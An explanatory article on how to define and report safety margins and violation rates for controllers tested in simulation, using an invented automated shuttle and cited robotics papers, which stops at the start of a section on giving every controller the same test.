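# What a valid safety-margin metric requires, and why a few simulated runs cannot show zero constraint violations

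## Constraints, violations, margins and simulated runs

A safety margin measures how far an automated system stays from something it must never do. For a vehicle, the margin might be its distance from a pedestrian minus the smallest distance permitted. For a robot arm, it might be the force limit minus the force the arm applies. Engineers mostly estimate such margins in a simulator, a program that computes step by step how a system and its surroundings change. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give two reasons for starting with simulation: real tests of an unfinished system can be too dangerous, and many systems are too complex for a mathematical proof of safety. Much of the evidence for a developer's claim that a system is safe therefore comes from simulated runs. How well those runs support the claim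 depends on exactly what the developer claims and on how the runs differ from one another.

In an invented example, an automated shuttle must stay at least 2.0 m from any pedestrian. Its developer simulates one trip, in which the shuttle comes no closer than 2.6 m to anyone, and reports "zero violations, 100 percent safe, 30 percent safety margin".

### What counts as a violation

A constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy at every moment, written g(x) ≥ 0. Here x is the state, meaning everything the simulator tracks at that moment (positions, speeds, headings), and g turns the state into a single number. For the shuttle, g(x) is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 2.0 m. The constraint boundary is the set of states where g(x) = 0, which for the shuttle means the nearest pedestrian is exactly 2.0 m away. A violation is any moment at which g(x) is negative. If the shuttle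 passes someone at 1.9 m for a tenth of a second, the run contains a violation, no matter how far the shuttle stayed from everyone else.

The safety margin of a run is the signed distance to the boundary at the run's worst moment. The shuttle's margin was 0.6 m, and the developer's figure of 30 percent is that margin divided by the required 2.0 m.

Constraints often begin as ordinary sentences. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, give the instruction "do not exceed 5 N on cable", which an engineer must turn into a force limit before a robot can obey it. They also list other meanings of safety in robotics, including stability, limits on the energy a robot puts into its surroundings, and human factors. A constraint covers only what somebody wrote into it, and how it combines conditions also matters. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two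 aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time, so 300 feet of horizontal separation is acceptable if one aircraft is at least 100 feet above the other.

Papers use different sign conventions for constraints, so anyone comparing margins across papers has to check the convention first. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the permitted states as those where a function is zero or more, which matches g(x) ≥ 0. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a positive value is a violation.

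Some authors also count breaches of softer limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) separates hard constraints on a simulated legged robot (no fall, no excessive impact, no contact except through the feet) from soft ones, such as a limit on the speed of the robot's body. The main controller exceeded that speed limit 11.58 percent of the time. A limit that the robot may exceed this often is a preference rather than a constraint in the sense of a condition that must hold at every moment.

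### Controllers, scenarios and seeds

The controller is the part of the system that chooses actions. In the shuttle, it reads the sensors and sets the steering and brakes. In a learned controller, a neural network makes these choices. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights by trial and error or from demonstrations. The developer then freezes the weights, and a safety claim applies to the controller with those fixed weights.

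A run is one simulated trial from start to end, also called an episode or rollout, but machine-learning papers often use the word to mean one complete training. For example, *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) reports 60 runs for small agents in a grid world. These are 60 trainings, and each trained agent was then tested on 64 maps.

A simulator may use physical equations, hand-written rules, recorded data or a learned model to compute a run. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference matters for assurance because a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises from them.

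A scenario is the set of conditions under which a run takes place: the street layout, the starting positions, the behaviour of other people and vehicles, and disturbances such as gusts or sensor faults. Curcio and colleagues define it as a starting state plus a sequence of disturbances. They draw the starting state uniformly from a stated region and the disturbances from a random process. This procedure defines a scenario distribution, the stated population from which the test runs are drawn and to which any resulting claim applies. For the shuttle, the distribution might cover weekday trips in daylight with up to six pedestrians, some of whom step out from behind parked vans. Removing the vans would produce a different, probably easier distribution, and any claim based on those runs would apply to that distribution instead.

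A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of apparently random draws a computer makes. The training seed fixes the randomness of training, so each training seed yields a different controller. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, it sets the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random choice of actions during learning, and training again with the same seed reproduces the weights bit for bit. A different seed can change the result a great deal. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes controllers for a low-cost robot arm that learned from the same 100 demonstrations by the same recipe. The controller from one training seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while the controller from another succeeded in 0 of 10, and in 0 of 10 again when the researchers retested it. No seed was consistently better across different amounts of demonstration data, so nobody could have picked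 the good one in advance.

The evaluation seed fixes the randomness in a test run of a finished controller. For the shuttle, this could be the noise on its distance sensor or the moment when a simulated pedestrian hesitates. The seed affects less of the run when the scenario specifies more of it. If the scenario lists every disturbance and the controller makes no random choices, the seed has no effect.

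Many papers write only "seed", without saying whether it controls training, evaluation or both. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), one seed controls the initial weights, the sampling during training and the randomness of evaluation. This is a reasonable way to report an average, but if five seeds give five different averages, a reader cannot tell from the spread alone whether the controllers differed or some of them had easier tests.

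A controller tested on too few seeds can get a high score through favourable starting conditions alone. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) therefore uses a fixed set of 50 evaluation seeds. The number was chosen after scoring a selection of agents on 100 seeds and finding that 50 were enough to tell typical improvements in average reward from luck. This does not show that 50 seeds are enough to detect rare violations, which may barely change the average.

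### Three claims in one sentence

The developer's report about the shuttle could mean any of these:

1. No violation occurred in the runs that the developer performed.
2. The violation probability, meaning the chance that a run drawn from the scenario distribution contains at least one violation, is below a stated number with stated confidence.
3. No violation is possible.

"Zero violations" most naturally describes what was observed. "100 percent safe" is ambiguous, because one clean run out of one is 100 percent, but a passenger will probably take it to mean that the shuttle cannot come too close to anyone. The 30 percent figure describes a single trip but reads like a property of the vehicle.

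To support the observation, the developer needs a complete record of the runs and a correct check of g(x) along each of them. The lunar robot paper words its result well, reporting no violation of any hard constraint "over the 5000 evaluated episodes". It also explains that the zero is a direct measurement, because the simulation continues to the end of the episode and keeps counting violations even though the training method stops giving reward after one. The shuttle's record supports a similar statement about one run.

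Trials without violations are evidence only about the system tested, and the same control rule may fail on another system. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated robots crossed a 10 m by 10 m area with ten randomly placed obstacles, under a naive rule that simply imposed the no-collision condition. The rule produced no collisions in 100 trials on a robot whose velocity the controller could set directly. On a robot with momentum, whose controller could set only the acceleration, collisions occurred in 87 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the top speed.

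Bounding the violation probability requires declaring the scenario distribution, freezing the controller, drawing test scenarios independently from that distribution and applying a statistical rule to the outcomes. A record without violations is not enough on its own. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) gives an example from a driving simulator. The car's perception is noisy, so a random run of the same lane change may or may not break the safety specification, and the violation probability is the chance that it does.

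Curcio and colleagues provide a good model for wording the claim. They certify, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that a scenario drawn from a named distribution has probability at most ε of leading to a constraint violation, or to performance below a stated floor, over a run of stated length. A developer can make this kind of claim only by specifying ε, δ, the distribution and the length. They also verify on newly drawn scenarios, separate from those used in training. If one of these produces a violation, they add it to the training set and restart the optimisation.

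Choosing ε is a separate question, and its unit matters as much as its value. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite thresholds of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. A probability per run is hard to interpret without knowing whether a run lasts ten seconds or a day.

He and colleagues use a similar threefold division with slightly different boundaries: empirical evaluation, proof that the risk is below a threshold, and proof of safety in all scenarios. Their empirical evaluation already includes a confidence interval computed from simulated tests. They object that the simulated distribution differs from the real one, so the interval may understate the real risk. A bound on the shuttle's violation probability in the simulator is therefore a legitimate claim about the simulator,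 but extending it to the street requires a further argument.

The claim that no violation is possible needs a proof, for a logical reason. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that safety is a statement about every input and every number of steps. One run that contains a violation refutes it, even if only the part up to the violation is observed. A run without violations rules out only one possible counterexample. The shuttle can meet pedestrians at infinitely many positions and speeds, so no finite list of runs can cover them all.

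A proof has to cover all the permitted cases with a single argument. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, uses a set of permitted states that a base controller never leaves, and a backup controller meant to steer the system into that set. Such arguments need a mathematical model of the system, and they scale badly. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can verify some properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large. They know of no self-driving vehicle that anyone has shown to be crash-free in real traffic.

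*Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports that all cases "achieve zero safety violation" in simulations of a robot arm under three rates of change in the disturbance. The paper also has a theorem, and the simulations check that theorem's margin condition. The generality of the result comes from the theorem, and the shuttle's developer has no equivalent.

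Some writers call a system "safe" without meaning that failure is impossible. Corso and colleagues describe a system as deemed safe if adequate exploration of the possible disturbances has found no failure, or if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. This usage is sensible among specialists who know the convention, but it is poorly suited to a headline figure of 100 percent.

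### Repeating a deterministic run

Suppose someone objects to the single run, so the developer runs the same simulation 999 more times. The closest approach is 2.6 m in every run. The developer now reports "zero violations in 1,000 runs".

If the simulator is deterministic, repeating a run with the same seed and starting state adds no information. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) defines a deterministic simulation as one that always produces the same result from the same history of states and actions. In two such runs, the shuttle starts from the same state. The controller receives the same sensor readings, including the same noise, because the evaluation seed is the same, so it chooses the same action. The simulator then computes the same next state, and this repeats at every step until the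 trip ends. The closest approach in the second run therefore had to be 2.6 m, as it was in the first. A thousand repeats would still provide only one independent observation, and their agreement would show only that the software is repeatable.

Repeating a test in a real simulator sometimes gives different results. Chance and colleagues ran each of six traffic tests 1,000 times in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. In the two tests with only pedestrians, positions agreed to within a picometre. In the tests with vehicles, the spread reached 7 cm without a collision and 59 cm with one. After the researchers discarded everything that followed a collision and every run with the computer above 75 percent load, the spread was below 1 cm in all six tests. In an earlier trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm,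 so the researchers did not consider 100 repeats enough.

Repeats are therefore worth doing as a check on the simulator, and a developer with 0.6 m to spare would want to know about a 7 cm variation. But variation that depends on processor load cannot replace variation in traffic, such as a child appearing between two parked vans.

Running newly drawn scenarios gives the developer new information about the shuttle. *SAVME* (2023), a method for finding failures of driving systems, samples its scenarios from a learned distribution to avoid running the same instance repeatedly. Changing only the evaluation seed is a partial solution, because a thousand seeds at the same crossing, with the same pedestrian on the same path, would show how the controller handles sensor noise there but would still test only one scenario.

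## Defining the margin relative to the constraint boundary

To compare runs from a thousand newly drawn scenarios, the shuttle's developer would need one number per run, and a reader would need to know how the developer calculated it. The shuttle's 0.6 m is an easy case because the shuttle has only one constraint, measured in metres. Most systems have several constraints in different units, and the way a developer combines them can greatly change the result.

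### Building the formula

With a single constraint, the margin is the smallest value of g(x_t) during the run, where x_t is the state at time t. For the shuttle, the margin was 0.6 m.

Now suppose the shuttle must also stay below 6.0 m/s, and its top speed on the trip was 5.4 m/s. Its margin on the speed limit is 0.6 m/s. Nobody can say whether 0.6 m is more or less than 0.6 m/s, so the developer divides each constraint's value by a declared scale s_i, a positive amount in that constraint's own units. The margin of the whole run is then:

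m = min over all constraints i and all times t of g_i(x_t) / s_i

If the developer uses the limits as scales, the pedestrian constraint gives 0.6/2.0 = 0.30 and the speed constraint gives 0.6/6.0 = 0.10. The margin m is 0.10, so a headline figure of 30 percent would describe the less critical constraint. If the developer instead scales speed by 1.0 m/s, the speed constraint gives 0.60 and m rises to 0.30, although the shuttle drove the same way. The developer should therefore declare the scales before the runs and report each constraint's margin in its own units next to m.

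Every s_i is positive, so dividing by it never changes a sign, and m is negative exactly when the run contains a violation, whatever the scales. Taking the minimum also prevents a large margin on one constraint from offsetting a poor margin on another, which a weighted sum would allow.

### Fixing the limit and the denominator

A developer who picks the limit after seeing the run can obtain almost any margin. With a closest approach of 2.6 m, a limit of 2.0 m gives a margin of 30 percent, a limit of 1.5 m gives 73 percent and a limit of 1.0 m gives 160 percent. The developer should fix the limit before testing and take it from an independent source, such as a regulation, a technical standard or a study of injuries.

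A limit that the system learns for itself causes a similar problem. In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a robot to predict how much clearance it needs at each point of a possible path, with a fixed minimum of 0.1 m. This is a sensible way to choose between paths, because a single fixed clearance causes detours in open rooms and risky shortcuts in cluttered ones. In one set of 300 simulated trips, their robot reached its goal 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent for a similar system with a fixed rule. But training also moves the predicted requirement towards the clearance that the paths actually have, so a test that used the prediction as its limit would partly compare the robot with its own behaviour. The fixed 0.1 m minimum would be a usable limit.

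Even with the limit settled, a percentage depends on its denominator. The same 0.6 m can appear as any of these:

| The developer divides 0.6 m by | Denominator | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| the required distance | 2.0 m | 30% |
| the distance the shuttle actually kept | 2.6 m | 23% |
| the distance needed to stop from 5 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 4.2 m | 14% |
| a typical error of the distance sensor | 0.1 m | 600% |

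Each of these could be useful. The last row, for example, would matter to an engineer who wants to know whether a sensor error could use up the margin. But "30 percent safety margin" has no definite meaning until the developer states the denominator. If the rule is only that a robot must not touch an obstacle, the most obvious denominator, the required distance, is zero, so the developer has to report the margin in millimetres or choose another scale.

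### Recording the worst moment correctly

The value of g must become negative exactly when the system crosses the boundary. If the developer records every approach closer than 2.0 m as zero, a pass at 1.9 m looks the same as a collision. Rounding distances to the nearest half metre changes 1.9 m to 2.0 m, so the record no longer shows a violation.

Averaging over time can hide a violation. Suppose the shuttle spends 59 seconds of a one-minute trip 10 m clear of its limit and one second 0.5 m past it. Its average margin is 9.8 m, but its margin at the worst moment is −0.5 m. Averages are still useful for designing controllers. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) build an average-based measure into the objective that a controller minimises as it plans ahead. When the requirements contain no "or" conditions, computers can solve the resulting optimisation problem quickly. A designer can use the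 average to find a good controller and still report the margin at the worst moment when testing it.

A simulator stores everyone's exact position, so the developer should compute g from those positions and not from the shuttle's sensor readings. If the sensor reads 0.7 m too long, a reading of 2.6 m means a true distance of 1.9 m, and the developer misses a violation. A pedestrian the sensor fails to detect is left out of the calculation. Random noise tends to make the minimum distance look too short, because the lowest of many readings is usually one with a large error on the low side. Hu and colleagues describe minimum measured clearance as a noisy proxy for whether a robot can follow a path, because errors in the robot's depth and motion estimates vary with viewpoint and movement. For training, they compute clearance from a map of the simulated building, with cells 5 cm wide by default.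 Such a map is fine enough to check a margin of 0.6 m but too coarse for one of 1 cm.

A simulator computes the state only at separate time steps, and the shuttle may come closer to someone between two steps than at either one. Suppose the shuttle moves at up to 5.4 m/s and pedestrians at up to 1.6 m/s, so the distance between them changes by at most 7.0 m/s, or 0.7 m over a time step of 0.1 s. If g is at least 0.6 m at every step, it can fall for at most half the interval before it has to rise again, so it can dip by no more than 0.35 m. The true margin is then at least 0.25 m, and the run contains no violations. With a time step of 0.2 s, g could dip by 0.7 m, so the same recorded values would not rule out a violation.

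Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (2007), prove a general result of this kind for timing requirements. If the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and the sampled values satisfy the requirement by a large enough margin, the continuous signal satisfies it too. A developer therefore needs some margin even to state that a single run contained no violation.

### From result to limit, or from limit to failure

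The shuttle stayed 0.6 m outside its limit, and the limit is 2.0 m from contact. People use "safety margin" for both distances. *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2005) calls it "a fuzzy term" and separates the two meanings. The licensing margin is the distance from a calculated result, such as the highest temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident, to the limit the regulator accepts. The barrier margin is the distance from that limit to the point where the casing or another barrier fails.

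The margin m is a licensing margin. The shuttle's barrier margin is also in metres, so the distances add up to 2.6 m from contact. The agency warns that adding margins does not work in general, because they may be in different units. For instance, the shuttle's margin on its speed limit is in metres per second, while the harm from driving too fast depends on whom the shuttle hits and how.

Anyone judging the shuttle needs to know how far the result is from the limit and how far the limit is from failure. According to the agency, regulators generally do not restrict how close a calculated result may come to the limit, provided it never exceeds it. This is reasonable if the limit is a long way from failure. A margin of 0.6 m outside the limit may be perfectly adequate if the limit was chosen carefully, but it means little if someone picked the limit because it was a round number. The agency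 also treats the point of failure as uncertain, which affects how much confidence a margin deserves.

The agency then considers including almost every possible scenario instead of a short list. Designers of early reactors analysed a limited set of accidents under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and checked that none exceeded the limit. The Three Mile Island accident showed that sequences of events outside this set also mattered. But when analysts include almost every possible scenario, some will exceed any limit they choose, so the smallest margin will be negative for good and bad plants alike.

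The agency solves this by requiring two steps in a fixed order. The analyst first adds up the frequencies of all scenarios that exceed the limit and checks whether the total is acceptably low. The total must pass this check before the analyst summarises the margins of the remaining scenarios, for example by averaging them with more weight on the more frequent scenarios.

A shuttle example shows why the order matters. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs each have a margin of 3.0 m and the other 10 contain violations, so the clean runs average 3.0 m. That average would be the same if 100 runs contained violations and the other 900 each had a margin of 3.0 m. A developer who reports only the average leaves out the most important fact, which is how many runs contained violations.

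Analysts also cannot drop a scenario just because it is improbable. Ten thousand scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of up to 1 percent. The agency accepts leaving scenarios out only if their combined contribution is negligible.

The agency gives an example of a scale with a physical basis. Substantial disruption of a reactor core begins at 1,800 °C, and the calculated temperature for one type of accident is uncertain by about 190 °C. The agency's safety index is therefore 1 for any peak temperature up to 1,610 °C, falls linearly to 0 at 1,800 °C, and stays at 0 above that. A peak of 1,705 °C scores 0.5. Because the range is public and has a stated reason, a reader can convert any score between 0 and 1 back to a temperature. However, peaks of 1,801 °C and 2,500 °C both score 0, so the agency also reports how often the temperature exceeds the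 upper limit alongside the average index. The margin m has no floor at zero, so it also records how serious a violation was.

### When the distance is positive but the shuttle cannot stop

Suppose a simulated run reaches its time limit while the shuttle is 2.6 m from a stationary pedestrian and driving straight at them at 5 m/s. If the shuttle was never closer to anyone during the run, the margin is 0.6 m and the run contains no violation.

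The shuttle can brake at 3 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and braking rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 25/6, or about 4.2 m. If the run had continued, the shuttle would have hit the pedestrian at about 3.1 m/s even under immediate full braking. To stop 2.0 m short, it would have had to start braking 6.2 m away.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set from the feasible set. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the constraints now. A controller's feasible set contains only the states from which that controller will keep satisfying them at every later moment, with probability one. Some states, including the shuttle's last state, are outside the feasible set of every possible controller. Whether other states are feasible depends on the controller. At 10 m and 5 m/s, for example,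 there is plenty of room to brake, but a controller that fails to notice the pedestrian will still cause a violation.

Their emergency-braking experiment has almost the same structure as the shuttle example. A vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle, the state consists of distance and speed, and the constraint is that the distance must not fall below zero. The researchers simulated maximum braking from a dense grid of states to find the boundary between states from which the vehicle can still stop in time and states from which it cannot. They then tested their own method and four earlier ones from 15 starting states. Three of the earlier methods failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. The fourth always stopped, but its driving cost, a score that includes braking effort and speed, was on average 39.44 percent above the best possible value, compared with 1.05 percent for the new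 method. Fifteen starting states are too few to estimate how often each method fails, but the failures show that training under a safety constraint does not guarantee that a controller respects stopping distances.

The shuttle's developer can deal with the problem in two ways. One is to let each run continue until the shuttle has stopped or passed the pedestrian. The other is to add a constraint that includes the stopping distance:

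g₂(x) = distance − 2.0 m − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

In the final state of the timed-out run, g₂ is 2.6 − 2.0 − 4.2 = −3.6 m, so the run now counts as a violation. The added constraint is stricter because it also counts runs in which the pedestrian would have walked out of the way in time. It also depends on the assumed braking deceleration and control delay, which the developer should declare in advance, like any other limit. On a wet road where the shuttle can brake at only 2 m/s², it would need 6.25 m to stop, and a control delay of half a second would add another 2.5 m. If a controller provably never leaves the set of states that satisfy the constraint, that set can also form part of a safety proof, but the developer can use the constraint in testing without one.

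### Requirements about time and alternatives

The minimum margin over all constraints and times is enough for rules of the form "always stay outside this limit". Other rules involve timing or alternatives, such as "whenever a pedestrian comes within 10 m, slow to below 3 m/s within two seconds". Engineers can write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. In its basic version, a run either satisfies a statement or does not.

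Two papers turned this yes-or-no answer into a number called robustness. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), Fainekos and Pappas gave each statement in a closely related language a value that reflects how far the signal is from breaking it. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler presented several measures of how far a run is from satisfying or violating a requirement, in time as well as in space. If the shuttle has two seconds to slow down and does so in 1.8, it has a time margin of 0.2 s, which a measurement in metres would not show.

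Robustness is usually computed by combining the values of a statement's parts. A basic condition g(x) ≥ 0 has the value g(x). "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. For the statement "always satisfy every constraint", with each constraint divided by its scale, these rules give exactly the formula for m.

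The rule for "or" applies to the aircraft that must be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. If they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the two values are −200 and 50. The larger is 50, so the aircraft satisfy the constraint with 50 feet to spare. Taking the minimum instead would wrongly indicate a violation of 200 feet.

Robustness computed this way can be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. If the aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, both values are 100, and so is the robustness. But the nearest forbidden combination is 500 and 100 feet, which is 100 feet away in each direction, or about 141 feet diagonally. In an earlier paper, Fainekos and Pappas explain that the exact distance is hard to compute and that their algorithm underestimates it, which is the right direction for an error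 in a safety claim. They also point out that the value describes only the recorded samples, not the continuous motion between them, so the check between time steps is still necessary.

### Barrier values and cost budgets

Robustness is a distance only if the basic conditions are distances, and developers often report quantities that are not, such as the value of a control barrier function. This function h of the state is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its boundary, and a controller uses it to limit how fast the system approaches the boundary. Hu and colleagues use the clearance minus 0.1 m as h, which is an ordinary distance, but they penalise any step in which h falls by more than 10 percent. The penalty does not measure distance, because a robot that moves from 0.6 m to 0.5 m outside the limit in one step is penalised even though it still has plenty of room.

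Many other functions have the same zero and the same sign. For the shuttle, "distance − 2" and "distance² − 4" are both zero at 2.0 m, but at 2.6 m the first is 0.6 and the second is 2.76. With braking included, a designer could use g₂, which is −3.6 m in the final state of the timed-out run. The designer could also use the highest speed at which the shuttle could still stop in time, minus its actual speed. That function has the same boundary, and its value in the same state is −3.1 m/s. A controller might work well with any of these functions, but a reader cannot conclude that a system with a barrier value of 2.76 keeps a greater distance than one with a value of 0.6.

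Cost budgets are even less like a distance to the constraint boundary. In constrained reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a budget on average. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods, uses the most common version of this constraint. In several of its tasks, the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot breaks a rule, such as by exceeding a speed limit or leaving a permitted area. A controller counts as safe if its average cost per episode, over 128 test episodes, is below 25.

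A controller that breaks the speed limit for 48 steps in half of its episodes and never in the other half has an average cost of 24, so it counts as safe despite these violations. This convention is reasonable for comparing learning methods, and Tomilin and colleagues let users choose a stricter budget. But even a budget of zero would not measure the margin, because a robot that passes 1 mm from an obstacle and one that passes 1 m from it both have a cost of zero.

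Hao and colleagues also object to cost budgets because an average cost does not show whether the system is moving towards a state from which it cannot recover. They replace it with a learned risk value between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when the controller will stay safe from the current state onwards. In the simplest version it equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation 10 steps away gives a risk of 0.90 and a violation 100 steps away gives 0.37. The risk value would have exposed the timed-out run immediately. But it measures how soon a violation will happen, so it is 0 for every state in the feasible set, no matter how close the system is to an obstacle.

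### A robot arm with and without a margin

A margin takes more work to define than a success rate, so a developer may reasonably ask whether it provides any extra information. Ziyi Hao (2026) compared the two in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, using a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move its tip to a goal past two vertical pillars, and at least one pillar blocked the straight line to every goal. The controller received the tip's position and speed and the goal's location, but no information about the pillars. It could learn their usual positions only through training, and the pillars drifted by up to 15 mm during each run.

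Hao trained one group of controllers with a penalty for every step spent inside a pillar and a small penalty for every step taken. A second group also received a penalty when the tip came within 80 mm of a pillar's surface, and this penalty increased as the tip got closer. Each group had 30 training seeds, and each resulting controller attempted 50 goals. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training, and Hao tested the finished controllers with radii of up to 55 mm. A run was a safe success if the tip reached the goal without a collision. Clearance was the smallest signed horizontal distance between the tip and any pillar's surface during the run. It could be negative because the simulated pillars were not solid and the tip could pass through them.

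| | With proximity penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean clearance, 30 mm pillars | 47.9 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| Collisions, 30 mm pillars | 0% | 6.5% |
| Safe success, 55 mm pillars | 89.4% | 9.5% |
| Collisions, 55 mm pillars | 5.3% | 90.4% |

At the training size, the difference in safe success was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.44), so those two percentages alone gave no reason to prefer either group. But the clearances differed by a factor of five, and with thicker pillars one group continued to work while the other almost always collided. The difference in collision rates at the training size was also a warning, but the similar success rates concealed it because the controllers with the proximity penalty ran out of time without touching anything in 5.7 percent of runs.

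The later difference arose because the controllers could not observe the pillars. They followed the same path whatever the radius, so every extra millimetre of radius removed a millimetre of clearance. At a radius of 55 mm, the group with the proximity penalty still had 22.9 mm of clearance on average. The other group's 9.6 mm was gone by the time the radius reached about 40 mm.

A larger penalty for collisions did not produce the same effect. Hao raised it to 25 and then 50 times its original value, with 10 seeds each, and the mean clearance was 9.9 mm and 17.3 mm. With the thickest pillars, only one of the ten controllers at 25 times and two of the ten at 50 times still had a safe success rate of at least 50 percent, compared with all 30 of those trained with the proximity penalty. The extra clearance came with paths that were about 19 percent longer. When Hao doubled the weight of the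 proximity penalty, clearance rose to 67.8 mm, but three of ten controllers almost never reached the goal.

The results also show why mean clearance is a poor summary. With 35 mm pillars, the group without the proximity penalty had a positive mean clearance of 4.6 mm but collided in 30.1 percent of runs. The group with the penalty had a mean clearance of 22.9 mm at the largest size and still collided in 5.3 percent. A developer should also report at least the lowest margin or a tolerance limit, which is a value that a stated share of runs will stay above with stated confidence.

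The 9.6 mm clearance may also overstate how far the tip stayed from the pillar, because the simulation checked for collisions only once per step. In a sample of runs without the proximity penalty, the tip covered its path of roughly half a metre in about ten steps, so it moved about 50 mm between checks. If the tip is 9.6 mm from a pillar of 30 mm radius at two successive checks and travels in a straight line between them, it can pass within 0.7 mm of the surface halfway. A clearance of 47.9 mm leaves much more room for this kind of error.

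The experiment covers one simulated reaching task with the pillars in fixed nominal positions. It measures distance only to the arm's tip, and Hao makes no claim about safety on a real robot. Passing through a pillar also carried little penalty under the original reward, which probably made the group without the proximity penalty collapse more steeply. Most importantly, the margin is a fixed buffer. A conventional planner given the pillars' positions and radius kept about 49 mm of clearance at every size and never collided, although its paths were more than twice as long. The learned controllers could not adjust in this way, and even those with the proximity penalty had begun to collide by a radius of 50 mm, where 0.9 percent of runs had collisions.

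## Choosing baselines for the comparison

In the robot-arm study, a clearance of 47.9 mm was informative because other controllers kept only 9.6 mm from the same pillars. The shuttle's 0.6 m margin has no such comparison. It would be a poor result if other controllers stayed 3 m outside the limit on the same trip, but a good one if the street were so crowded that the best of them managed only 0.7 m. A rate of zero violations also needs a baseline, because any controller would achieve it on an empty street.

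A baseline is a named controller or standard that a developer tests under the same conditions and compares a result against. Developers need different baselines to answer different questions, so most need more than one.

### A shuttle that never moves

The easiest baseline to build is a controller that keeps the shuttle still. Suppose the shuttle stays at its starting point and nobody comes closer than 8 m. It has no violations and a margin of 6.0 m, ten times that of the shuttle that made the trip, but it transports no passengers. This controller will rank first in any report that gives only margins and violations, so the developer has to report task success as well.

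The comparison should combine the two results into one number, the safe success rate, which is the share of all runs in which the system completes its task without a violation. The stationary shuttle scores zero. Runs that end at the time limit stay in the denominator, since otherwise a controller could improve its score by not finishing difficult trips.

The developer cannot calculate the safe success rate from separate totals for arrivals and violations. If the shuttle arrives in 270 of 300 runs and 12 runs contain violations, the rate could be anywhere from 86 to 90 percent. It is 86 percent (258 runs) if all the violations happened on completed trips, and 90 percent (270 runs) if they all happened on unfinished trips. The developer has to check each run for both arrival and violations.

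Even a stationary shuttle sometimes violates the constraint because pedestrians walk up to it, and no controller could have prevented these violations. The developer might then apply the constraint only while the shuttle is moving, provided they decide this before testing the real controllers.

### Controllers that do the task

A classical controller follows rules or a planning algorithm that an engineer wrote, and it is not trained. For the shuttle, it might drive slowly and brake whenever anyone is within 15 m. Comparing a neural network with this baseline shows whether the network achieves anything that simple rules do not, and engineers can usually explain the baseline's failures.

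The previous release is the most important baseline for someone deciding whether to install an update, because they are choosing between the old controller and the new one. But a bad release is easy to beat, so improving on it is only weak evidence that the new controller is good enough.

Testing the same controller without its safety component shows how much that component contributes. Suppose the new controller has an emergency brake that can override its neural network. The developer can switch off the brake in the finished controller, which shows how often the brake prevents a violation, or train another network without a brake from the start. That network may learn to drive more cautiously, so the two tests can give different results.

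Here are invented results for the shuttle in 300 scenarios:

| Controller | Arrived | Runs with a violation | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Classical | 171 | 2 | 56.7% |
| Previous release | 285 | 12 | 91.7% |
| New release | 279 | 3 | 92.3% |
| New release, brake off | 288 | 9 | 93.3% |

Of the systems that move, the classical controller has the fewest violations, but it fails to arrive in 43 percent of runs. The last two rows show a weakness of the safe success rate. It is higher for the shuttle with its brake off, because a shuttle stuck behind a van and a shuttle that passes someone at 1.9 m each count as one failure. The developer should therefore report the margins alongside all three columns.

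### Giving every controller the same test

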